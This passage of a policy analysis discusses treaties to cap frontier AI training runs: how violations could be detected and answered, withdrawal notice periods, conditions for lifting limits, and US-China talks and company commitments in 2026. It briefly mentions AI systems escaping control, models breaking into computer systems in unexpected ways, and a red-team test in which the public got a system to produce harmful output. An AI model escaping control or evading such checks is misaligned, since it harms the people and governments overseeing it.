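Researchers have published few estimates of response times for AI, so the table relies mostly on agreements about other weapons.

| Response | Time needed | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on demand | Up to 5 days (chemical weapons) or 24 days (Iran deal) | Confirms it |
| Shutdown of a declared site | Minutes if rivals hold the keys; otherwise as long as the owner resists | Stops it |
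| Chip embargo | Days or weeks to announce | Almost none |
| Sanctions | Days to months to impose, often years to work | None unless the government gives in |
| Cyberattack or missile strike | Hours or days, if prepared in advance | Delays or stops it |
| Restarting one's own training | Days to months, depending on what was dismantled | None |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice, but the host can keep them out of a disputed site for another 108 hours. The Iran deal allowed disputes over access to last up to 24 days. A state with a million H100-equivalents could finish one of the largest training runs of 2025 in half that time. It could also wipe the chips before letting inspectors in, whereas uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*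 suggests that inspectors work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, which would avoid most of this delay at declared sites but not at hidden ones.

An embargo would not affect chips a violator had already installed. It is also a weaker threat against China than it used to be, because the United States already restricts sales to stay ahead. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also limited remote access to some advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Four days later Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). China could also retaliate by cutting off exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium. An embargo would work better against a small country without its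 own chip industry.

The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions quickly, as it did five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea tested another bomb in 2009. The United States and China, the two countries most able to break out, can each veto the council's resolutions, so it could not act against either. The Iran deal's snapback of sanctions avoided the veto, but only because the council had already passed sanctions that could return.

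*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke of ETH Zurich, also describes a more favourable arrangement in which members hold keys to each other's AI data centres. Any member could stop the others' development by withholding its key. But Finke does not count on this technology being available. Without it, he thinks, little besides damage to its reputation would discourage a great power from cheating. A government that expected superintelligence to make it self-sufficient might not care about its reputation, because it would no longer need to trade with the others.

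### Secret violations and open withdrawal

A state that openly withdraws from the agreement gives the others more warning than one that cheats. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a forbidden training run takes 117 days. If the state gives four months' notice and waits for it to expire before starting, the others have nearly eight months before training ends. If it starts in secret and they find out after two months, they have less than two months left. With a million chips, the run takes 12 days, so open withdrawal still gives more than four months' warning, but a secret run would finish before the others found out.

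Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly an outsider might catch up. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so if the notice period were longer, members might still be bound by the limit when the outsider began training. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites require longer notice.

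The same short period gives the remaining members less time to prepare for a departure than MIRI's draft, which requires a departing state to give a year's notice and surrender chips. But Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs, and a government facing MIRI's terms might cheat instead of giving notice.

A state can also abuse a notice period. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that it owed only the one remaining day of notice. Other governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid, but this did not prevent North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

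### Whether rivals would restart their own training

A government that discovered a violation would probably first consider resuming its own training. It could do so without another country's permission, public proof or an attack. Aguirre's proposed pause relies on the threat of resumed training, and Gan's model assumes that the leading country would respond this way.

American thinking about China suggests the same. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Nobody Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large that lead would have to be, although the United States has stayed months ahead in evaluations over the past year. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* attributes much of the anxiety to misleading claims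 about Chinese advantages in other areas. If a steady lead in peacetime does not reassure American officials, an ambiguous report of a secret Chinese data centre could easily persuade them to restart.

A pause in nuclear testing ended in a similar way. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty or inspections. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. The United States tested a bomb underground two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. By then the Soviet Union had exploded more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever. Although American scientists had kept their laboratories throughout the pause, they still needed more than seven months for the atmospheric tests, which took the most preparation.

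Restarting training makes sense for a government that mainly fears being overtaken, but a second project adds to the danger if the government fears that developers will lose control of AI. Members could agree in advance on a smaller response, such as letting the others carry out one run of the same size under inspection, so that a single violation would not have to end every limit. This would do little good if the violator's run had already produced the model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

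### How the limits would end

Finke reviewed eight agreements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None includes a condition for ending the agreement once it has succeeded. Most deal only with a member that wants to leave early. For AI, he compared several possible conditions for raising a training cap and rated each by his own judgement. The table lists four.

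| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

He gives the most weight to how well a condition reflects the real risk, which favours the condition in the last row, but nobody knows how to write that condition precisely. In one test he describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Treaty members relying on the first test would have judged the system safer than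 it was.

Counting incidents has other problems. A group that wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and years of safe use of small models would be weak evidence that much larger ones are safe.

Finke therefore proposes to settle the conditions later. The limits would last five years, and a new organisation would spend that time working out when development could safely resume. Its conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI systems that escape control. Members would then decide whether to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

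The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study damage to the ozone layer. They agreed on cuts two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, so that restrictions start immediately and only the rules for lifting them are left to be agreed later.

MIRI's halt has no end date. The conditions for lifting it include a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong measures against misuse, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. The two designs differ most when members disagree. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could veto an end to the limits, although the other could still withdraw. Under Finke's, a member that wanted the limits to end could refuse to extend them. A government would probably find it easier to sign up for five years than for an indefinite period, but a deadlock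 over extension would favour whichever side wanted the limits to end.

Finke acknowledges that a known end date would also encourage companies to prepare for it. At the fourfold yearly growth assumed earlier, they could attempt a run after five years about 1,000 times as large as at the start. Finke would raise the cap gradually. Three tenfold increases would raise it 1,000-fold, and inspectors and safety researchers could study the new models after each one. Companies would have a strong incentive to press for the next increase as soon as possible.

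### What American companies and politicians have accepted

In 2026 the idea of slowing AI spread from researchers to the heads of AI companies. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* drew attention to the possibility of giving safety research time to catch up, according to the newsletter essay *America First*. The essay discusses whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

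Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to giving the evaluators access. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, the news site ETV Bharat reported. The promises from Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover the size of training runs.

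Later that month, Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. A former official of the committee that screens foreign investments in the United States examined it in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The official says any government lawyer would remove this wording from a binding agreement because nobody could prove a company had broken it. The companies' only firm commitment is to meet regularly and set standards.

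At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Neither commitment limits the size of the models a company can train.

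Trump has sent mixed signals. Before his September summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In November he rejected global regulation again, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Then on 20 November he told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that he gave no details and promised in the same briefing to keep pushing for new American data centres.

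Going further has some support in Congress. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, published an essay about the danger of losing control of AI. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Voters from both parties also opposed unrestricted data-centre construction in the midterm elections, but much of that opposition concerns noise and pollution and may not translate into support for a treaty with China.

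### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in May 2026, at a summit in Beijing, to start talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Negotiators discussed AI in September during wider trade consultations.

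At their summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to more talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the governments did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share. The next exchange was due by November.

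On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. He expects the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested they might develop procedures for handling AI agents that nobody could control, or the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

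The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced little that anyone could enforce. Trump and Xi reached an oral understanding on human control of military decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and Trump announced his guardrails the next day. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. By early December, the public results of the dialogue included neither a limit on training nor a promise to announce large runs.

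### What China wants

Chinese leaders talk about AI risks more readily than Trump does, but they have not publicly proposed a training cap in these talks. Global Times reported that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. His remarks do not confirm Trump's claim that China also wants to leave AI as it is, but a government can support human control and still train larger models every year.

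A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. The two-country council in MIRI's treaty would give China a great deal of power but would be hard to reconcile with Beijing's support for the United Nations.

The dispute over chips is probably a bigger obstacle. Two Chinese specialists interviewed by Global Times, a state-run newspaper, focused on carrying out what the leaders had already agreed. One of them, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, said the United States needed to address the harm from its new chip restrictions. A training limit would require China to reveal how many chips it has, including smuggled ones, to the United States, which is trying to keep China from getting them. China would probably demand looser export controls in return,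 but many of the Americans who want to slow AI, including Amodei, want tighter ones.

China already has experience that could help it license training runs. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes its compulsory registration and testing system for AI models, which regulators built over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. Local enforcement is less certain. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local officials protected their industries by tampering with monitoring equipment, and the central government had to send its own inspection teams. Officials might similarly protect an AI company that was important to their city's economy.

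### The first steps on offer

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI incidents, testing and military use, while researchers have proposed most of the measures that would lead towards a training limit.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | What a training limit would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about AI incidents | Agreed in September; not working in mid-November | Notice of large runs before they start |
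| Exchange of testing methods | Expected by Bessent | Tests whose results both governments accept |
| Human control of military decisions | Oral understanding | Separate rules, since this does not affect training |
| "Joint guardrails" | Announced by Trump without details | A written text that covers training |
| Outside audits of American companies | Auditors due by 31 December | Similar audits in China, and a way to share the results |
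| Exchange of data on chips | Proposed by researchers | Agreement to reveal chip numbers |
| Trial inspections | Proposed by researchers | A site that each country will open |

The incident channel is the easiest of these to extend. Once each government had assigned officials to send and receive alerts, governments could also use the channel to announce large training runs, as the nuclear powers do with missile launches. But these announcements would reveal plans, whereas an accident may already be public when the alert is sent. Companies would have to tell their government about their largest projects months ahead, and the government would have to pass some of that information to a rival.

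Comparing testing methods would reveal less about either country's plans, and both could benefit. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the American lead in testing and safety may not last, so useful discoveries could come from China too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that even cooperation on safety carries risks. For example, a test for whether a model can help design a biological weapon also shows what the testers know about designing one.

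Sharing data on chips and holding trial inspections would do the most to prepare for a training limit, but they are also the steps on which the United States and China have the most to hide. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires in January, so chips and minerals may take up much of the meeting.
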